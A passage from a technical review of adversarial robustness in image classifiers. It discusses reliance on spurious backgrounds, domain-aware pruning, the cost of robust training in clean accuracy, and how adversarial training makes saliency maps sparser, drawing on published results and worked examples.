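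ImageNet-9 isolates the background better. Its images show objects pasted onto a background from either the same class or a random class, and the difference in accuracy measures how much a network relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger difference than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. For a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the background didn't match the bird.

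The robust networks are also less accurate, and a network that recognises objects poorly might rely more on the background. The robust ResNet-50 had 56.1% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one. But the ℓ∞ networks lost about as much clean accuracy as the ℓ2 networks and showed the effect less consistently, so lost accuracy is unlikely to be the only cause.

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious colour to CIFAR-10, tinting most images of five classes red and most images of the other five green. The network was more accurate under attack when the correlation between tint and class was stronger, as long as the test images had the same tints. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so an attacker with that budget could not remove it, and the network could resist attack while relying on a spurious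 feature.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, argue that the trade-off has exceptions. They studied a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, varying how often the spurious feature agreed with the label and how cleanly each feature separated the classes. To make the analysis tractable, they perturbed the data against one classifier and trained a second on the perturbed data.

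With ℓ∞ perturbations and a moderate spurious correlation, the second classifier was often more accurate on balanced test data, where the spurious feature carries no information about the label. When the correlation was severe, it was more accurate only if the core feature was easier to learn than the spurious one. ℓ2 perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy. Standard adversarial training on synthetic data showed the same pattern.

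This may help explain why ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on backgrounds in some of the networks Moayeri and colleagues tested. Their theory explains why ℓ∞ training need not increase that reliance, but not why the training would reduce it. However, Wang and colleagues tested only synthetic data with two features, and acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images. The evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on backgrounds is fairly strong. For ℓ∞ training, the effect depends on the data, and nobody can yet predict it reliably for a real dataset.

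Distributionally robust optimisation addresses spurious correlations more directly. It minimises the largest expected loss over a set of possible data distributions, whereas adversarial training averages over one distribution and looks for the worst perturbation of each input. In the most common version, Group DRO, the distributions are groups within the training data, such as landbirds over water. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and needs a group label for every training example (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). Researchers usually judge it by worst-group accuracy, which *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines as the lowest accuracy on any group of test examples. Group DRO reweights the groups but does not change the inputs, so it does not protect against small perturbations. It also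 has no guarantee for distributions outside the chosen set, such as images in a style that none of the groups contain.

### Domain-aware pruning

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) removes weights from a network to try to improve its accuracy on new kinds of images. The method starts with a ResNet-50 trained on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and computes the gradient of the loss for each weight separately in each domain. If a weight's gradients all have the same sign, training on any of the domains would move it in the same direction, which suggests that the weight encodes something general. If the signs conflict, the method is more likely to remove the weight. It learns which weights to keep without changing their values.

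They tested each network on a domain that it had not trained on:

| Dataset | Dense | 40% sparse | 80% sparse | 80% sparse, smallest weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (7 classes) | 85.7% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 46.9% |
| OfficeHome (65 classes) | 67.7% | 69.9% | 62.3% | 17.8% |

The 40% sparse networks beat the dense ones on both PACS and OfficeHome. At 80% sparsity, accuracy held up on PACS but fell by more than five points on OfficeHome. Sazdar and colleagues say that 80% sparse networks keep over 98% of the dense networks' accuracy on unseen domains, but the figure is 92% for OfficeHome and about 95% on average over five datasets. The gain on PACS was uneven, with accuracy rising from 79.2% to 83.2% on sketches but falling from 97.9% to 92.4% on photographs.

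Removing the smallest weights did far worse, but this test skipped the retraining that normally follows that kind of pruning. When Sazdar and colleagues switched off the comparison between domains, results barely changed at low sparsity but worsened at high sparsity. Learning which weights to remove may therefore account for much of the benefit of light pruning.

They also attacked the dense and 80% sparse networks, neither of which had trained on adversarial examples. These are the accuracies under PGD on images from the unseen domain:

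| ε | PACS, dense | PACS, 80% sparse | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, 80% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 85.2% | 67.3% | 62.2% |
| 1/255 | 46.1% | 65.0% | 24.8% | 36.1% |
| 2/255 | 24.4% | 46.2% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| 4/255 | 11.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| 8/255 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

The sparse networks do much better against small perturbations, but both kinds of network fail almost completely at a perturbation size of 8/255. The differences are smaller under FGSM. At 2/255, the sparse network is ahead by 8.2 points on PACS and 3.3 on OfficeHome, and at 8/255 it is slightly behind on OfficeHome.

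These attacks are too weak to show how robust the sparse networks are. Sazdar and colleagues ran PGD for only five steps at budgets up to 1/255 and ten steps at larger ones, and they used neither AutoAttack nor any gradient-free attack. Pruning can also change the scale of a network's class scores, which can cause gradient masking. Accuracy falls close to zero as the budget grows, so PGD is not failing completely, but a stronger attack could still narrow the gap at small budgets.

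Sazdar and colleagues also did not include an adversarially trained network in the comparison, so it is unclear how the gain from pruning compares with that of a standard defence. They did not attack a network pruned without the comparison between domains either, so the gain may have nothing to do with removing domain-specific weights. They suggest that attackers also exploit these weights, but acknowledge that disagreement between domains and sensitivity to input perturbations are different quantities.

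## How much ordinary accuracy does robust training cost, and why?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than undefended networks of the same design. On standard image benchmarks, the average difference is about 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the attack. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. More training data seems to have removed much of the loss on CIFAR-10, but some of it may come from the images themselves.

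### The measured cost

Papers on robust training rarely report how accurate an undefended network would have been. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The undefended references include the best and the median models on public leaderboards, and a network with the same architecture as the robust one. These are the mean gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

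| Benchmark | Robust models | Best undefended model | Median undefended model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) |

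Comparing a robust model with the best undefended model overstates how much robust training lowers accuracy. The best undefended ImageNet model in the comparison has 91.0% accuracy, but it is a stronger network, and ordinary training would not bring a ResNet-50 close to that. Comparing models with the same architecture removes more than half of the ImageNet gap.

Many architectures popular in robustness research have no published result for ordinary training, so for 94 models Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is matched with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. This probably makes the gap on CIFAR-10 look slightly too small, because the proxy's accuracy is 95.34%, while another small WideResNet, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 96.0%.

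On CIFAR-100, the proxy seems to distort the result in the opposite direction. Bunzel reports that the most robust model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, falls 20.21 points below its proxy. This implies that the proxy's accuracy is 95.34%, which is exactly its accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. This looks like a mix-up between the two datasets, so 13.96 points is a safer estimate of the gap than 17.47, although it is based on only ten models.

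Even matching architectures exactly doesn't control for the training recipe. For instance, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ comparison used extra data. But the ImageNet figure is close to the seven points Swin-B lost when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues held the starting network fixed. Only two models in the whole comparison beat their matched reference, each by less than half a point.

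The loss of ordinary accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget ε. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, as ε shrinks to zero, adversarial training approaches a classifier with the shortest decision boundary among those with the lowest possible clean error. Any unavoidable loss of accuracy must therefore come from budgets that are not vanishingly small.

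### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task in which robustness necessarily lowers ordinary accuracy (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is y times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. The sign of this average matches the label 99.87% of the time, so an ordinary classifier will rely on it. An ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature against the label, which moves the mean to −0.03y and makes the sign wrong 99.87% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only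 this feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

No classifier can achieve both the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy. One with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of inputs, so it misclassifies at most a fifth of the 5% whose reliable feature is wrong. On the rest of that 5%, it must follow the weak features against the reliable one. The attacker can reverse the weak features of the other 95% of inputs, which makes each look exactly like an input from the opposite class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier gets at most a fifth of these right, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

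More data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for another artificial task, where the clean error of adversarial training stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible even with unlimited data, except in a special case. In the models studied in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), the trade-off comes entirely from features that are useful but easy to perturb.

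Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Dropping the small weights of the linear score likewise raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

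### Are the classes far enough apart?

The artificial task has overlapping classes, and real images may not. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distances were well above twice the usual budget, after they removed a few duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN and the ImageNet subset:

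| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If whole classes are this far apart, assigning each input to the class that contains the closest possible image gives a perfect classifier. A CIFAR-10 image that moves by 0.031 is still within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

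But gaps between sampled images are weak evidence that the classes themselves are separated, because points in thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart. The task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for it is both accurate and robust. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the version with 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair with different labels would differ by more than 4 in some feature, compared with 2ε = 0.12. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

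The proof also assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image of each class, but training supplies only a sample. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, compared with 93.81% of test images for the undefended network. The robust network fitted the training images almost perfectly, so most of its extra errors on test images came from poor generalisation.

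### Too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed why robust learning can need many more examples. Suppose each of 10,000 features has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A linear classifier can use one training example as its weights. A new input from the same class as that example scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

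But most of each weight is noise. The absolute weights add up to about 40,000, so an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000 and reverse nearly every prediction. Setting the weights to the average of 25 examples cancels much of the noise. The typical score is still about 10,000, but the attacker can now lower it by only about 5,800.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for d features and a fixed budget, robust learning in this setting needs roughly √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. The lower bound is smaller by a logarithmic factor and holds for every learning algorithm. Unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, enough data gives both high clean and high robust accuracy.

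On real images, the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy varies with the amount of training data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets of MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy by acting as data augmentation. As they used more of the original images, the improvement disappeared, and then adversarial training reduced clean accuracy. Adding far more data has had the opposite effect, raising the clean accuracy of robust networks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy, about eight points below its undefended counterpart. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with hundreds of millions of synthetic images had 93.68%, and its robust accuracy was also far higher.

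That is only two or three points below the 96.0% of an undefended WideResNet-28-10. The comparison favours robust training, because the undefended network was much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. Still, clean and robust accuracy rose together, which suggests that the original eight-point loss was avoidable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

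### Too little capacity

A network may also be too simple to be both accurate and robust. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example in which every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 40,000 features, the sum favours the correct label by 800 on average, with a standard deviation of 200, so a linear classifier is almost perfect. But an attacker who changes each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000, which is enough to reverse its sign.

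Rounding every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up removes the perturbation completely. The trade-off therefore comes from using a linear classifier, not from the data. Rounding takes little computation, but Nakkiran also constructed tasks in which a robust classifier needs exponentially more computation than an accurate one. In those tasks, one part of the input reveals the label but is easily perturbed, so a robust classifier has to compute the label from the rest of the input, which is much harder.

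Capacity matters for very small networks, as Mądry and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain well why standard-sized networks lose accuracy on CIFAR-10, because these networks can fit nearly all the training images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights that beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, using the same amount of training compute. The smaller network had 93.11% clean accuracy and 71.59% robust accuracy. Their scaling laws predict that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. These results suggest that some robust networks are larger than they need to be, though they don't show that a network can lose most of its weights after training.

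### Budgets that change the image

Adversarial training assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the correct answer. If a perturbation turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a deer and the label remains "horse", the network learns to ignore features that distinguish horses from deer. It may then confuse the two in ordinary pictures.

A study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggested that attacks within the standard CIFAR-10 budget can change an image so much that its label no longer fits. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the perturbed versions, and the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of those, most of the human participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. Preliminary results suggested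 that attacks during training can create such images too.

These images also weaken the argument from separation. No two CIFAR-10 images from different classes are within 0.2 of each other, but about 280 of the test images are within 8/255 of a picture that most participants would put in another class. The study was small and its participants were not independent, so the exact number is uncertain.

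Other researchers have looked for the resulting insensitivity directly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes attacks that change what an image shows without changing the network's prediction. Networks trained for ℓp robustness were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that even training with conservative perturbation budgets made networks too insensitive. These experiments support the mechanism, but they don't measure how much it reduces clean accuracy.

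### What narrows the gap

Better generalisation can improve both clean and robust accuracy without extra images. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, to adversarial training. On SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.51% to 85.20%, but robust accuracy fell slightly. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes many newer methods that modify or reweight training examples near the decision boundary, and also aims to raise both kinds of accuracy.

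Another approach is to combine two finished networks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, mix the class probabilities of an accurate undefended network and a robust one:

(1 − α) · p_standard + α · p_robust

They first make the undefended network put all its probability on its chosen class. When the two networks disagree, the robust network's choice wins if the robust network rates it more than (1 − α)/α more probable than the undefended network's choice. On CIFAR-100, α is 0.986, so a lead of about 1.4 percentage points is enough.

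This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues widen the difference by transforming the robust network's class scores, which shrinks small leads and preserves large ones. The undefended network then decides mainly when the robust one is unsure. Choosing the transformation and α takes four numbers and no further training. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

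| Dataset | Robust network | Undefended network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 98.50% / 0% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 91.38% / 0% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 86.18% / 0% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

The mixture recovers about half of the difference in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a little over a third on the other two datasets, while losing about one point of robust accuracy. Because the transformation can hide useful gradients, Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to the design. Without one of these adaptations, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97% instead of 41.80%. With all the adaptations, the gradient-free Square Attack found no further adversarial examples.

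The mixture runs two large networks for every input, which adds 25% to the computation on CIFAR-10 and doubles it on ImageNet. It is also harder to audit, since a prediction can come from either network. The system as a whole gives up less ordinary accuracy for robustness, but the robust network inside it is no more accurate than before.

### Unequal costs between classes

Average accuracy hides large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared ordinary and PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images:

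| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

Cats lose 23.5 points of clean accuracy and ships only 2.9. Cats also gain the least robustness in return.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose that on a single feature the compact class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The best threshold for clean data is −0.34, which misclassifies 5% of the compact class and 12% of the spread-out class. An attacker with ε = 1 effectively moves each mean one unit towards the other class. The best threshold under attack is 0.24, which misclassifies 1% of the compact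 class and 19% of the spread-out class on clean data. Average clean error rises by less than two points, but the increase comes entirely from the spread-out class, which was already harder to classify.

The pattern also appears in other networks. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculated a certified robustness score for each class in 17 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 attacks. Cats had the lowest score in 76% of the models. More robust models tended to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes, although this gap can grow simply because all the scores are higher.

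Xu and colleagues propose giving more weight during training to classes whose errors are well above average. Newer methods adapt the strength of the attack to each class or optimise robustness for the worst class. But equalising the classes can reduce overall accuracy or robustness, as adjusting the weight of each class did in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020).

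## Does robust training make a network easier or harder to interpret?

Robust training usually makes a network's saliency maps easier to read. For an ordinary image classifier, the map often looks like dots scattered over the picture, but for an adversarially trained one, the map tends to follow the object. A clean map can still mislead, because it may leave out pixels that the network relies on, or change noticeably when the image barely changes. The map also describes only the inputs, so the features inside the network may be no easier to understand.

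### Sparse maps in linear models

In a linear model, the saliency map is simply the vector of weights. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied what adversarial training does to these weights when the model predicts a number y and the loss is the squared error. An ℓ∞ attacker can always push the prediction ε‖w‖₁ further from y, so training minimises the average of

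(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

This resembles the lasso, a standard method for sparse regression that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the squared error. Both methods can set weights to exactly zero, because reducing a weight from 0.01 to zero lowers the ℓ1 norm as much as reducing it from 3 to 2.99. The ℓ2 norm, which matters under ℓ2 attacks, barely falls when a small weight is set to zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables to predict how far the disease would progress. As ε grew, ℓ∞ training dropped variables much as the lasso does. ℓ2 training behaved more like ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights without removing any. At an ε of about 0.3, however, the ℓ2-trained weights all fell to zero together.

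Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, showed that training a linear classifier against an ℓ∞ attacker shrinks the weights of weak features. A feature's strength is the average of y·x, where x is its value and the label y is +1 or −1. If the strength is below ε, the most the attacker can change any feature, and the feature is independent of the others within each class, a training step moves its weight towards zero on average.

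In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the reliable feature has strength 0.9, each weak feature has strength 0.03, and the attacker has ε = 0.06. For a small positive weight, the average step is proportional to the feature's strength minus ε. This difference is 0.84 for the reliable feature and −0.03 for a weak one. Without an attacker, the step for a weak feature would be proportional to +0.03, so all 10,000 weak features would gain weight. The theorem describes a single average step, not the final weights.

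### From sparse weights to sparse maps

In a deep network, the map is no longer the same as the weights. Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training plus an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. They drew the maps with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by that feature's change along the path.

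They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all entries of a map have the same size and approaches 1 when a single entry dominates. For the linear scores from earlier in this report, it is 0.4 with weights (3, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and 0.8 with weights (3, 0, 0, 0, 0). The table shows how much each method raised the Gini index over ordinary training, and how many percentage points of clean accuracy it lost:

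| Dataset | Adversarial: Gini gain | Adversarial: accuracy lost | ℓ1 penalty: Gini gain | ℓ1 penalty: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom (tabular) | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (tabular) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The ℓ1 penalty worked about as well as adversarial training on the two tabular datasets, where the models were linear, but it barely helped on images, where the models were deep networks. The penalty makes the weights sparse, but a deep network with sparse weights can still respond to every pixel, whereas adversarial training acts directly on that response.

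### A theorem for networks with one hidden layer

For small ε, ℓ∞ training acts much like an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient, which suggests why the maps become sparse. But this argument concerns a penalty at individual training points and isn't enough to predict what kind of network the training will produce.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result about the trained network itself. It covers two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The argument runs as follows:

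1. Replace the attack on the loss with an attack on the output. For an example with label 0, the penalty is the most that a perturbation within ε can raise the output. For label 1, it is the most that a perturbation can lower it.
2. Add weight decay, a penalty of λ times half the sum of the squared weights.
3. Let ε shrink. Divided by ε, the penalty from step 1 approaches the dual norm of the input gradient, which is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attacker.
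4. Let the numbers of training examples and neurons grow while ε and λ shrink, for instance with n examples, n neurons and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). Both penalties fade but the ordinary loss does not, so the network approaches a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary loss.
5. If several classifiers tie for the lowest loss, the penalties decide between them. The winner minimises the average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ plus α times a measure of the function's complexity, where α is the limit of λ/ε.

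A small example with two input features illustrates the last step. Lunk and colleagues made both labels equally likely inside a central square, so the data did not determine where the decision boundary should run. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary. ℓ∞ training produced a boundary with horizontal and vertical stretches, along which only one feature affects the output. ℓ2 training produced a roughly diagonal boundary, so both features mattered.

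The theorem has several limitations. It requires weight decay to shrink at the same rate as ε, whereas engineers usually keep weight decay fixed. It also assumes that training finds the best weights or comes very close. The objective in step 1 matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, not including cross-entropy, although the two objectives gave similar results in experiments.

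Ties are also rarer than the theorem may suggest, because it assumes that data can appear anywhere in the input region. With a loss equal to the absolute error, classifiers can tie only where both classes are equally likely. With cross-entropy, there is a single best function, so in the limit the penalties cannot affect which function is selected. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which leaves far more freedom in the choice of function, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. It identifies a pressure towards sparse gradients but doesn't predict how sparse a real image classifier's gradients will be.

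### How sparse the maps are in practice

Lunk and colleagues also tested larger networks, training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ∞ budgets and examining existing ResNet-50s for ImageNet. As the budget rose, the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient fell, and more of the gradient's entries lay below a fixed threshold. Neither change proves that the gradient maps became sparser, since shrinking every entry by the same factor would produce both.

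They therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm and doesn't change when all entries shrink by the same factor. It runs from 0, when all entries have the same size, to 1, when only one is nonzero. Hoyer sparsity rose with the budget on both datasets. In a network with one hidden layer that distinguished frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the variant from the theorem.

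ℓ2 training did not have this effect. It made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust and lowered the ℓ1 norm of their gradients, but Hoyer sparsity changed little and even fell slightly as the budget grew. This is good evidence that the sparsity comes from the shape of the ℓ∞ budget and not from robustness in general.

Even the ℓ∞ maps are only loosely sparse. In the ImageNet networks, most gradient entries were extremely close to zero, but very few were exactly zero. A map with a few bright pixels on a dark background therefore doesn't prove that the dark pixels have no effect on the network's output, because many tiny sensitivities can add up, as they do in an ℓ∞ attack.

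### Choosing a norm to shape the map

If an ℓ∞ budget leads to an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, other budgets should produce other kinds of map. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, turned this into a design method. They start with the penalty they want on the gradient and derive the matching rule for the attacker. In place of a fixed budget, the attacker can pay a cost h(δ) for each perturbation:

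max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) − h(δ)

To a first approximation, this adds a penalty h*(∇ₓL) to the loss, where h* is the convex conjugate of h. The penalty is the largest value of δ·∇ₓL − h(δ) over all δ. Gong and colleagues used this to create two alternatives to the ℓ1 penalty.

The group norm divides the image into patches, takes the square root of the sum of squared gradient entries in each patch, and adds up the results. It favours maps in which whole patches are dark, so the bright areas tend to be connected. The matching attacker can change every patch, but the change in each patch can't exceed a fixed ℓ2 length.

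The elastic net adds a squared ℓ2 penalty to the ℓ1 penalty, which should make the pattern of bright pixels more stable. It corresponds to an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to ε₁ freely, while a larger change δᵢ reduces the attacker's gain by (|δᵢ| − ε₁)²/(4ε₂). If the gradient at a pixel is g > 0, the best change is ε₁ + 2ε₂g. The net gain is then ε₁g + ε₂g², which is exactly the elastic net penalty for that pixel.

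Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, mostly using single-step attacks. To judge the maps, they used DiffROAR, a score that Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) introduced in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* It compares two new networks, one trained on images that keep only the pixels with the largest gradients and the other on images that keep only those with the smallest. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, so it is positive if the bright pixels in the map are more useful for classification than the dark ones.

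| Penalty on the gradient | Gini index | DiffROAR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 46.53% | 1.81% | 89.04% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.01 | 56.73% | 2.95% | 90.46% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.05 | 62.04% | 2.12% | 84.13% |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.10 | 65.53% | 1.97% | 78.85% |
| Group norm, ε = 0.10 | 50.07% | 2.57% | 86.83% |
| Group norm, ε = 1.00 | 52.70% | 0.40% | 83.80% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.35% | 3.24% | 87.67% |

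A light ℓ1 penalty improved all three measures. Strengthening it made the maps even sparser, but DiffROAR fell almost back to its original level and clean accuracy dropped by more than 11 points. With the strongest group penalty, DiffROAR was worse than with ordinary training. The differences in DiffROAR are small, so the exact ranking of the penalties is uncertain, but the maps clearly did not become steadily more informative as they became sparser.

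An experiment on artificial images suggests why. Some pixels in these images revealed the object's class and others only its location. ℓ1 training improved how well the maps marked the class-revealing pixels, raising recall (the share of these pixels that were marked) from 44.5% to 65.1% and precision (the share of marked pixels that were correct) from 16.2% to 30.8%. But training suppressed the weaker clues along with the noise. Recall on the location pixels, which Gong and colleagues scored as a separate category, fell from 9.9% to 6.4%.

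The method can also make maps more closely match where people look. Gong and colleagues used recordings of where bird experts looked when identifying species, and penalised gradients elsewhere in the image. The overlap between the brightest 5% of the map and the experts' gaze rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The training changes the network rather than editing the map, so the map is still the network's true gradient.

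Adding the penalties directly to ordinary, non-adversarial training did not produce structured maps in these experiments. Other researchers have obtained clearer gradients with a direct penalty, so the penalties may have failed here because they are hard to optimise.

### What people make of the results

Ross and Doshi-Velez ran one of the earliest tests with human participants, a pilot study with 11 people. Participants looked at adversarial images of digits, not saliency maps, and chose the two most plausible labels for each. If a network's gradients reflect what makes a digit look like a 3 or an 8, an attack that follows those gradients should produce an image that resembles the new digit.

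On MNIST, participants chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made to fool the gradient-penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Ross and Doshi-Velez counted a network's mistake as reasonable if participants ranked the target first or second, or found the image unrecognisable. Reasonable mistakes rose from 26.0% for the ordinary network to 41.8% for the gradient-penalised one on MNIST (p = 0.07), and from 63.3% to 81.5% on SVHN (p = 0.08). The study was too small to be conclusive, and it included no adversarially trained network.

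Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked people about the maps themselves. They showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision maps from three networks: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an added smoothing step. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how well each map explained the network's decision and how far it made them trust the classification:

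| Training | Sufficient explanation | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants clearly preferred the maps from robust networks, though some described the unsmoothed ones as "sharper but incomplete". The ratings measure only how convincing a map is. Participants did not have to predict what the network would do with a new image or notice that it was using the wrong evidence. People could therefore trust a map more than they should because it matches what they expect to see.

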